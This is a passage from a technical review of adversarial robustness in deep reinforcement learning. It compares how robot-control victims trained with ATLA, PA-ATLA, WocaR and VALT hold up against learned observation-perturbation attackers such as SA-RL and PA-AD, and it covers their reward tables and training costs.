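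| HalfCheetah | −128 | 2,839 | 3,504 | 3,235 |
| Hopper | 871 | 1,528 | 1,806 | 1,020 |
| Walker2d | 540 | 281 | 2,359 | 1,625 |
| Ant | −404 | 3,196 | 2,408 | 2,700 |

PA-ATLA still leads ATLA only on Ant, where SA-PPO beats both. ATLA leads PA-ATLA on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, but only the Hopper lead is clear. The other two leads are not much larger than one standard error, so for those robots we can fairly conclude only that PA-ATLA's large advantage of 2021 disappeared, not that ATLA is better.

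PA-ATLA's poor results may partly reflect poor training. Its natural reward on Hopper was 2,522, compared with 3,449 in Sun and colleagues' paper, and on Walker2d it was 3,370, compared with 4,178. Victims that perform this much worse without an attack will usually also do worse under attack. ATLA's natural reward on these two robots was slightly higher than reported in 2021, so the problem did not affect ATLA.

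The sharp difference between SA-RL and PA-AD also disappeared. With the more damaging version of each attack, ATLA victims earned slightly more under PA-AD than under SA-RL on three robots and 318 points less on Ant. In 2021 they had earned less under PA-AD on every robot, by up to 3,545 points. The neutral SA-PPO victims also did at least as well under PA-AD as under SA-RL on every robot except Walker2d, where they earned a negligible 12 points less. PA-AD was therefore no longer the stronger attack in general, and adaptation to SA-RL can't explain ATLA's new results.

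The SA-PPO victims in this comparison also have an LSTM, unlike those in the 2021 experiments. They are close to the control those experiments lacked, a victim with both a memory and the regularizer but no attacker in training. Compared with this control, ATLA's lowest reward is 665 points higher on HalfCheetah, 278 higher on Hopper and 2,078 higher on Walker2d, but 788 lower on Ant. The gains on HalfCheetah and Hopper are less than two standard errors. The gain on Walker2d is large, and the ATLA victim achieved it without the regularizer.

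Ant is the most important case because the combination of memory, regularizer and alternation produced one of ATLA's most impressive improvements there in 2021. In 2025, memory and the regularizer did better on Ant without alternation. This undermines the earlier claim that alternation made the Ant victim robust, but it does not prove that alternation is harmful on Ant, because the result covers only one median victim per method.

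### Why ATLA's score on Ant under PA-AD rose from 220 to 2,408

The other scores for ATLA's Ant victims help narrow down why the reward of the same method under the same kind of attack increased tenfold. The 2025 figures for SA-RL and PA-AD come from the more damaging of the PPO and SAC versions.

| Test | No attack | MAD | RS | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 5,359 | 5,240 | 4,136 | 3,765 | 220 |
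| Nakanishi and colleagues | 5,433 | 5,298 | 3,825 | 2,726 | 2,408 |

The two victims perform almost identically with no attack and under MAD. If the newer victim were more robust in general, it should also have scored higher under SA-RL, but it scored more than 1,000 points lower. It improved only under PA-AD, so a likely cause is that the PA-AD attackers it faced were weaker. Nakanishi and colleagues trained more attackers than the 50 that Sun and colleagues used, so a shortage of attempts would not explain weaker attackers, but they may have searched a less suitable range of settings.

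PA-AD was also much weaker in 2025 against ordinary PPO victims on Ant. It reduced their reward to −2,580 in 2021 but only to −404 in 2025, a difference of 2,176 points, which nearly matches the 2,188-point rise in ATLA's score. This evidence is weakened by a difference between the ordinary victims. MAD, which involves no training and so depends less on the tester's skill, left the 2021 victim with 1,759 points and the 2025 victim with 2,968, so the newer victim was somewhat harder to attack, perhaps because it had a memory.

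Longer training is another possible cause. Nakanishi and colleagues list 20 million environment steps for ATLA on Ant, whereas the earlier papers list 10 million. The 20 million includes the steps used to train the attacker, so the runs may have been equally long. Luck may also have contributed, because each figure comes from a single victim and two victims trained the same way can have different weaknesses.

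Sun and colleagues' search for PA-AD attackers, run on the 2025 victim, would help settle the question. For now, 2,408 is an upper bound on that victim's worst-case score, and it doesn't apply to other victims. A new ATLA victim trained for Ant can't be relied on to keep 2,000 points under PA-AD, because one such victim has already scored below that.

### The attacker's learning algorithm

A victim can also be robust to SA-RL attackers trained with one algorithm and weak against those trained with another. ATLA's training attacker learns with PPO, and most testers use PPO too. Nakanishi and colleagues' results on Walker2d and Hopper show how much can depend on this choice:

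| Task and victim | SA-RL with PPO | SA-RL with SAC | PA-AD with PPO | PA-AD with SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, SA-PPO | 4,101 | 293 | 3,967 | 281 |
| Walker2d, ATLA | 3,416 | 2,359 | 3,284 | 2,406 |
| Walker2d, PA-ATLA | 1,765 | 2,574 | 1,834 | 1,625 |
| Hopper, SA-PPO | 1,528 | 3,686 | 2,188 | 3,278 |
| Hopper, ATLA | 1,806 | 2,602 | 2,050 | 2,508 |
| Hopper, PA-ATLA | 1,020 | 2,739 | 1,530 | 3,088 |

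On Walker2d, SA-RL reduces the ATLA victim's reward to 3,416 when the attacker trains with PPO and to 2,359 when it trains with SAC. Switching to SAC has a far larger effect on SA-PPO. With only PPO attackers, SA-PPO's lowest reward is 3,967 and it ranks first. The SAC attackers reduce that to 281, which puts it last, below ordinary PPO. They used only four training runs, compared with about 70 for the PPO attackers.

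Using SAC alone would be no better. On Hopper, the PPO attackers are stronger against all three victims. On Ant, SA-RL reduces the ATLA victim's reward to 2,726 with PPO but only to 5,247 with SAC, which is barely a reduction. It is unclear why each algorithm does so much better on some robots than on others, so a thorough test needs both.

These results also include some of the best evidence that robustness from alternating training can carry over to attackers trained with a different algorithm. ATLA's Walker2d victim trained only against a PPO attacker, yet under SA-RL with SAC it scored about 2,000 points higher than the SA-PPO victim. It was still far from reliably safe, since its single-episode scores had a standard deviation of 1,721.

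In a variant of PA-ATLA tested on Ant, the victim learned with SAC and trained against a PA-AD attacker that used PPO. It scored 4,077 under newly trained attackers of that kind but −354 when PA-AD used SAC. This drop is not good evidence that the victim had adapted to PPO attackers, because a SAC victim trained with only the smoothness regularizer, without an attacker, also fell, from 3,351 to 68.

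### Other budgets and attacks linked over time

Both sets of robot results use the budgets the victims trained with. A real sensor may be off by more than the developer assumed, and Schott and colleagues found, with attacks of a fixed size, that robustness at one budget does not guarantee robustness at another. On BankHeist, PA-ATLA's advantage over the regularizer grew when the budget tripled. This is encouraging, but the result covers only one game and an attack PA-ATLA had trained against.

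Attackers may also differ in how their changes relate from one step to the next. An SA-RL attacker can make a joint reading too high at one step and too low at the next, while a badly calibrated sensor is more likely to stay too high for a long time. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023) study attacks whose changes are linked across steps in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*. They treat the problem as a two-player game with incomplete information and train towards an approximate equilibrium. They report more robustness than earlier methods, both when the changes are linked and when they are not.

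If linked changes must also stay within the usual box, SA-RL could have made any linked attack. The worst linked attacker therefore cannot do more damage than the worst unrestricted one, so a victim with a high true worst-case reward would be safe from both. A high score under SA-RL does not guarantee this, because SA-RL may never have found an attack that drifts slowly.

He, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, build an attacker designed to link its changes over time. It is a transformer, a network designed for sequences, trained on recorded attacks. It reads several stretches of recent history of different lengths, so that each change can follow on from earlier ones. It is steered towards more damaging changes by a separate estimate of how much each one helps the attack, so it can learn even from mediocre recorded attacks. He, Yu and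 colleagues report that it outperforms the existing reward-based attack by about 3 percent on Atari games, simulated control tasks and a football game.

That is a small gain compared with the difference between PPO and SAC attackers on Walker2d. The budget is also different, since it limits the Euclidean length of the whole change at each step. With a limit of 0.15 on Ant, an attacker could alter one reading by 0.15 or all 111 by about 0.014 each, whereas the usual box lets it alter all 111 by 0.15. The same $\epsilon$ therefore allows a much weaker attack under the Euclidean limit, and a victim's scores under the two budgets are not comparable.

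He and colleagues argue that earlier learned attacks are weak because they do not connect each change to the ones before it. Lemma 1 shows that the best attacker against a frozen victim without memory does not need such connections, so any advantage they bring must come from making a good attack easier to find. Attackers that connect their changes have more to exploit in victims with memory, including the ATLA victims that were the most robust in the 2021 tests.

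## What alternation costs, and cheaper substitutes

Papers usually measure the amount of training in environment steps, but the published step counts for ATLA differ. Zhang and colleagues state 5 million steps for Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah and 10 million for Ant. Nakanishi and colleagues, who used the same code and settings, list 10 million for the first three and 20 million for Ant.

The 2021 figures probably count only the victim's steps, though the paper does not say so. The victim and the attacker take equal turns in ATLA, so including the attacker's steps would double the total. Nakanishi and colleagues' off-policy version of alternation, which takes its attacker settings from ATLA, also suggests that the figures leave out the attacker's steps. Its attacker trains for 2,441 rounds of 2,048 steps, or about 5 million steps, on the three smaller tasks, in addition to the victim's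 own steps. On Ant, it trains for twice as many rounds.

In the 2025 comparison, ATLA took twice as many steps as ordinary PPO, which trained for 5 million on the smaller tasks and 10 million on Ant. Zhang and colleagues trained ordinary PPO for 2 million steps on the smaller tasks. If their ATLA figures omit the attacker's steps, ATLA took five times as many steps as PPO on those tasks.

### Counting the whole bill

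An ATLA run on Walker2d takes about 5 million steps for the victim and 5 million for the attacker. The 21 victims that Zhang and colleagues trained per method therefore require about 210 million steps, and the eight in the 2025 comparison require about 80 million.

Searching for settings takes additional training. Trying three values each for the attacker's two learning rates and its entropy bonus gives 27 combinations, which would take 270 million steps at one run each. Results vary so much between runs that one run is a poor guide to a combination, but 21 runs of each would take 5.7 billion steps. Zhang and colleagues describe their search for ATLA's settings as small and don't give the number of runs.

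Testing takes a large share of the computing time. The PA-AD paper gives the time needed to train one test attacker of each kind, and the last two columns below show that time multiplied by typical numbers of attackers. All figures are in GPU-hours.

| Task | One SA-RL attacker | One PA-AD attacker | 150 SA-RL attackers | 50 PA-AD attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 1.92 | 1.46 | 288 | 73 |
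| Ant | 4.88 | 3.76 | 732 | 188 |

A thorough test of one Walker2d victim therefore takes 361 GPU-hours, or 15 days on a single GPU, and a test of one Ant victim takes 38 days. The attackers can train in parallel, but the total GPU time stays the same. Running 150 SA-RL attackers against all 21 Walker2d victims would take more than 6,000 GPU-hours, which helps explain why Zhang and colleagues ran that attack only on the median victim.

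By comparison, one run of off-policy alternation on Walker2d took Nakanishi and colleagues 17.8 hours. About 16 such runs would fit in 288 hours, though the hardware may not match. A developer who switches to a defence that needs less compute still has to run the test, because a victim trained without an attacker needs it too. The switch saves the attacker's training steps and the search for its settings.

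### Stopping early

Shortening the runs is the simplest way to reduce computation, and PA-ATLA should lose less performance from this because of PA-AD's head start. The table gives rewards under PA-AD after Sun and colleagues' shorter runs, which lasted 2 million steps on the smaller tasks and 5 million on Ant.

| Task | ATLA, short run | PA-ATLA, short run | ATLA, full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 477 | 1,024 | 1,232 |
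| Walker2d | 516 | 1,072 | 1,224 |
| HalfCheetah | 856 | 1,670 | 2,576 |
| Ant | −18 | 2,403 | 220 |

With equally short runs, PA-ATLA earned about twice as much reward as ATLA on the smaller tasks and far more on Ant. But the claim that PA-ATLA needs fewer steps to reach ATLA's robustness holds only on Ant in this table. On the other three robots, the short PA-ATLA run ended below the full ATLA run even under PA-AD, the attack PA-ATLA trained with. Under SA-RL, the full ATLA run did better on all four robots. The reduction in steps on Ant is also uncertain, because the 2025 comparison did not reproduce ATLA's extreme weakness to PA-AD there.

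### WocaR: a worst-case value without an attacker

Liang and co-authors proposed worst-case-aware robust RL (WocaR) in 2022. It removes the learned attacker but still accounts for the long-run damage an attacker could do. Alongside its ordinary value estimate, the victim learns a second action-value function $\underline{Q}$, which estimates its return if the worst attack starts at the next step and never stops:

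$$\underline{Q}(s,a) = r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\min_{\hat s' \in B(s')} \underline{Q}(s', \mu(\hat s'))\right],$$

where $\mu(\hat s')$ is the victim's mean action when it observes $\hat s'$. This is the earlier equation for $\tilde V$, rewritten for actions. In the traveller example, $\underline{Q}$ is low for the step onto the narrow bridge.

The difficult part is computing the minimum over all permitted observations. Nakanishi and colleagues first pass the whole box $B(s')$ through the victim's network to get a lower and an upper bound on each component of the action. They then use gradients to search within those bounds for the action with the lowest $\underline{Q}$. The policy update raises a weighted mixture of the ordinary value and the worst-case value. Both the budget and the weight on the worst case start at zero and grow, so the victim can learn to walk first.

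These computations run inside the networks, without extra simulation. But the bounds can be too wide. If two motors always move together, separate bounds on each still allow one to be high while the other is low, and training with $\underline{Q}$ then prepares the victim for an attack that cannot happen.

In the 2025 comparison, WocaR trained for 2 million steps on the smaller tasks and 10 million on Ant. On Walker2d its lowest reward under attack was 3,791, the best of any PPO method and above ATLA's 2,359. On Hopper its lowest reward was 1,575, slightly below ATLA's, and on HalfCheetah it was 1,566, less than half of ATLA's.

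On Ant, PA-AD attackers trained with SAC reduced WocaR's reward to −637, its lowest under any attack and worse than ordinary PPO's lowest of −404. The same victim scored 4,496 under MAD and 4,821 under RS, so a tester with only hand-designed attacks would have thought it very robust. Nakanishi and colleagues used a WocaR victim without memory but gave the other PPO methods memory where the code allowed it, so the comparison may understate what WocaR can do.

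### Why stored experience suits alternation badly

SAC keeps up to a million past steps in a replay buffer and learns from them repeatedly. In the 2025 comparison, it needed only 0.5 to 3 million steps, depending on the task, so combining it with alternating training seems like a natural way to reduce the number of training steps.

An ordinary victim can reuse a stored step $(s, a, r, s')$ because the simulator's response to action $a$ in state $s$ stays the same as the victim learns. The attacker instead stores $(s, \hat s, -r, s')$, where $s'$ depends on the action the victim takes after observing $\hat s$. In the earlier corridor example, reporting cell 4 in place of cell 5 made the victim step left with probability 0.9. If the victim later learns to step right when it observes cell 4, the buffer will still contain many left steps, and an attacker that learns from them will keep sending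 a report that no longer works.

Nakanishi and colleagues avoided this by pairing a SAC victim with a PPO attacker, using PA-AD on Ant. The buffer stores true states, and the current attacker alters the observations anew each time the victim trains on a stored step. Each record is then correct, but the mix of states is still out of date because earlier victims and attackers determined which states the robot visited. If the attacker has just learned to tip the robot backwards, it leads the robot into states that the buffer hardly contains, so the victim has little experience from which to learn to recover.

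The PPO attacker also cancels most of the saving in simulation. It needed 5 million steps on the smaller tasks and 10 million on Ant, which was 77 to 91 percent of all steps in the run. When the attacker was always present, the victim became too pessimistic to learn properly, especially on Ant, so Nakanishi and colleagues left the attacker out half the time.

### VALT: reading the attacker off the victim's critic

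The main proposal of the 2025 paper, virtual alternative training (VALT), is based on a symmetry. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the victim's average return from taking action $a$ in the true state $s$, given that the attack continues afterwards. If the attacker reports $\hat s$, the victim draws its action from $\pi(\cdot|\hat s)$. Since the attacker gains what the victim loses, the report is worth

$$Q_{\text{att}}(s,\hat s) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot|\hat s)}\left[Q(s,a)\right]$$

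to the attacker. The victim's critic therefore already contains everything the attacker would have to learn from experience.

In the corridor, suppose that from cell 5 a left step is worth 2 to the victim and a right step 10. If the victim receives a truthful report, it steps left with probability 0.2, for an average of $0.2 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 10 = 8.4$. If it is told that it is in cell 4, that probability rises to 0.9 and the average falls to 2.8. The attacker can tell that the false report is better for its purposes without trying it.

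The critic attack does the same calculation with a myopic $Q$. To make $Q$ account for later attacks, VALT puts the attacker $\nu$ into the critic's own update:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat s'\sim\nu(\cdot|s')}\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi(\cdot|\hat s')}\left[Q(s',a')\right].$$

(The full version also has entropy terms and a penalty that keeps the attacker close to random noise.) Nakanishi and colleagues prove that, once this update has converged for a frozen victim, the attacker's value function is the negative of the victim's.

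VALT's two variants use the two softened attackers described earlier under bounded rationality. VALT-SOFT uses the smooth one, whose temperature controls how strongly it favours damaging reports. At a temperature of 4, the value used on Walker2d and Ant, an attacker choosing between the two reports above would send the false one 80 percent of the time. A small network is trained on stored states to imitate this distribution, and is reset every 1,000 or 2,000 steps so that it doesn't get stuck on one kind of attack.

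VALT-EPS uses the other one, which puts an extra weight $\kappa$ on the worst observation. It has no attacker network and searches for that observation with two gradient steps. During training, $\kappa$ rises from 0 to 1. By the end, the attacker always uses the worst observation it can find, so any remaining softness must come from the imperfect search.

Apart from this, the two variants train in the same way:

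1. Run the victim in the simulator, usually with altered observations half of the time, and store the true states.
2. Draw a batch of stored steps, alter each next observation with the current attacker, and update the critic.
3. Alter the current observations too, and update the victim towards actions with a high $Q$ in the true state. On every task but Walker2d, this update includes the smoothness regularizer.
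4. In VALT-SOFT, retrain the attacker network when it is due.

Altering the observations in step 3 was essential. With both this and the regularizer removed, VALT-EPS's natural reward on Ant fell from 6,251 to 3, and VALT-SOFT's fell from 3,293 to 993. A likely reason is that the attacker keeps finding harder observations but the victim never trains on them, so the critic becomes increasingly pessimistic. Nakanishi and colleagues saw a similar collapse on all four tasks when they combined WocaR with SAC, since WocaR also leaves the attacker out of the policy update.

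The attacker in step 2, which makes the critic look ahead, matters less. Removing it while keeping the regularizer lowered VALT-SOFT's lowest attacked reward on Ant from 2,757 to 1,398. For VALT-EPS, the reward fell from 1,487 to 1,155, a difference within the uncertainty from 20 test episodes.

### What the substitutes achieved

The table shows the lowest reward each SAC method earned under attack in the 2025 comparison, with millions of environment steps in parentheses. Regularized SAC uses the smoothness regularizer but no attacker.

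| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAC | −51 (1) | 2,979 (0.5) | 337 (1.5) | −1,953 (3) |
| Regularized SAC | 2,026 (1) | 2,947 (0.5) | 5,180 (1.5) | 68 (3) |
| SAC victim, PPO attacker | 1,823 (6) | 3,198 (5.5) | 1,343 (6.5) | −354 (13) |
| VALT-EPS | 4,647 (1) | 3,212 (0.5) | 3,442 (1.5) | 1,487 (3) |
| VALT-SOFT | 3,584 (1) | 2,986 (0.5) | 4,981 (1.5) | 2,757 (3) |

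VALT-SOFT did at least as well as ATLA on every task, using between a twentieth and a seventh of the steps. Its leads over ATLA on HalfCheetah and Ant are too small to be meaningful. Its lead on Hopper is large, but SAC with no defence has nearly the same lead, so the gain is due to SAC. On Walker2d, the regularizer alone was enough. VALT clearly helped on HalfCheetah and Ant, where both variants scored well above regularized SAC.

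Off-policy alternation used more than four times as many steps as VALT on every task but scored higher only on Hopper, where it beat VALT-SOFT. It did worse than regularized SAC on HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Ant, although only the Walker2d gap is convincing. The outdated collection of states and the sharp saddle point discussed earlier are possible causes.

VALT's scores also depend on a choice made after testing. Nakanishi and colleagues trained each variant with and without the regularizer and reported whichever version was more robust. On Walker2d, adding the regularizer lowered VALT-EPS's score from 3,442 to 323 and VALT-SOFT's from 4,981 to 2,838. On Hopper, removing it lowered VALT-SOFT's score from 2,986 to 650. No rule predicted which setting would fail, so someone using VALT on a new robot would have to test both thoroughly, which takes the resources described above.

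On Ant, typically two of eight VALT-SOFT seeds settled on a poor policy, and three did when the attacker was at full strength from the start. Gradually lowering the attacker's temperature from 1,000 to 4 made all eight seeds train stably, and the median victim's lowest reward under attack was 3,022. A schedule like this may save more computation than any change to the algorithm, because developers would discard fewer runs.

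VALT lowers natural reward. On HalfCheetah with no attack, ordinary SAC earned 10,985, while both VALT variants earned about 6,000. The trade-off between natural reward and reward under attack depends partly on the share of experience collected under attack. For VALT-SOFT without the regularizer, natural reward was 9,083 with no attacked experience, 7,782 with half and 6,100 when all of it was attacked, while the lowest reward under attack rose from 1,290 to 2,660 and then 3,329.

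### Fewer steps, but not many fewer hours

Counting hours instead of steps makes VALT's advantage much smaller. These are the training times on one type of GPU:

| Task | Regularized SAC | SAC victim, PPO attacker | VALT-EPS | VALT-SOFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 7.7 | 13.5 | 9.7 | 10.1 |
| Hopper | 3.7 | 10.3 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Walker2d | 11.2 | 17.8 | 14.1 | 14.8 |
| Ant | 23.4 | 47.9 | 30.1 | 31.0 |

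On Walker2d, VALT-SOFT used less than a quarter as many steps as off-policy alternation but took 83 percent as long. MuJoCo simulates steps quickly, so most of the time goes to updating networks, and VALT replaces simulated steps with extra network calculations. The number of steps matters far more when each step is slow, as with a detailed simulator or a real robot.

VALT's critic can also be used to test a victim with a simple gradient attack, which needs no training. On Ant, this attack reduced VALT-SOFT's reward to 2,757, while the best of dozens of learned attackers reduced it only to 3,684. It can't replace learned attackers, because on HalfCheetah it reduced VALT-SOFT's reward only to 4,480, while SA-RL reduced it to 3,584. But it takes minutes, so it makes sense to run it first and reject weak victims before training attackers against the rest.

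### Training against a frozen attacker

A developer could also train one SA-RL attacker against an ordinary victim, freeze it, and train new victims on the observations it alters. On Walker2d, the attacker would take about two hours to train and could be used to train all 21 victims. Lemma 2 applies for the whole run, so each victim trains in one fixed POMDP. Stored altered observations also stay valid, which removes the main obstacle to using a replay buffer.

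But the frozen attacker no longer responds to the victim, so the victim can overfit to it, as the inverting victim does in the coin-toss game. On a robot, the frozen attacker exploits another network's weaknesses, which the new victim does not share, so the new victim may learn to resist this attacker while keeping weaknesses of its own.

Freezing works better for errors that don't depend on the victim, such as recorded faults from a real sensor. VALT-EPS collects experience under a fixed source of this kind, uniform random noise, because searching for the worst observation at every simulator step would take too long. It does that search during updates instead, where the attack can adapt as the victim changes.
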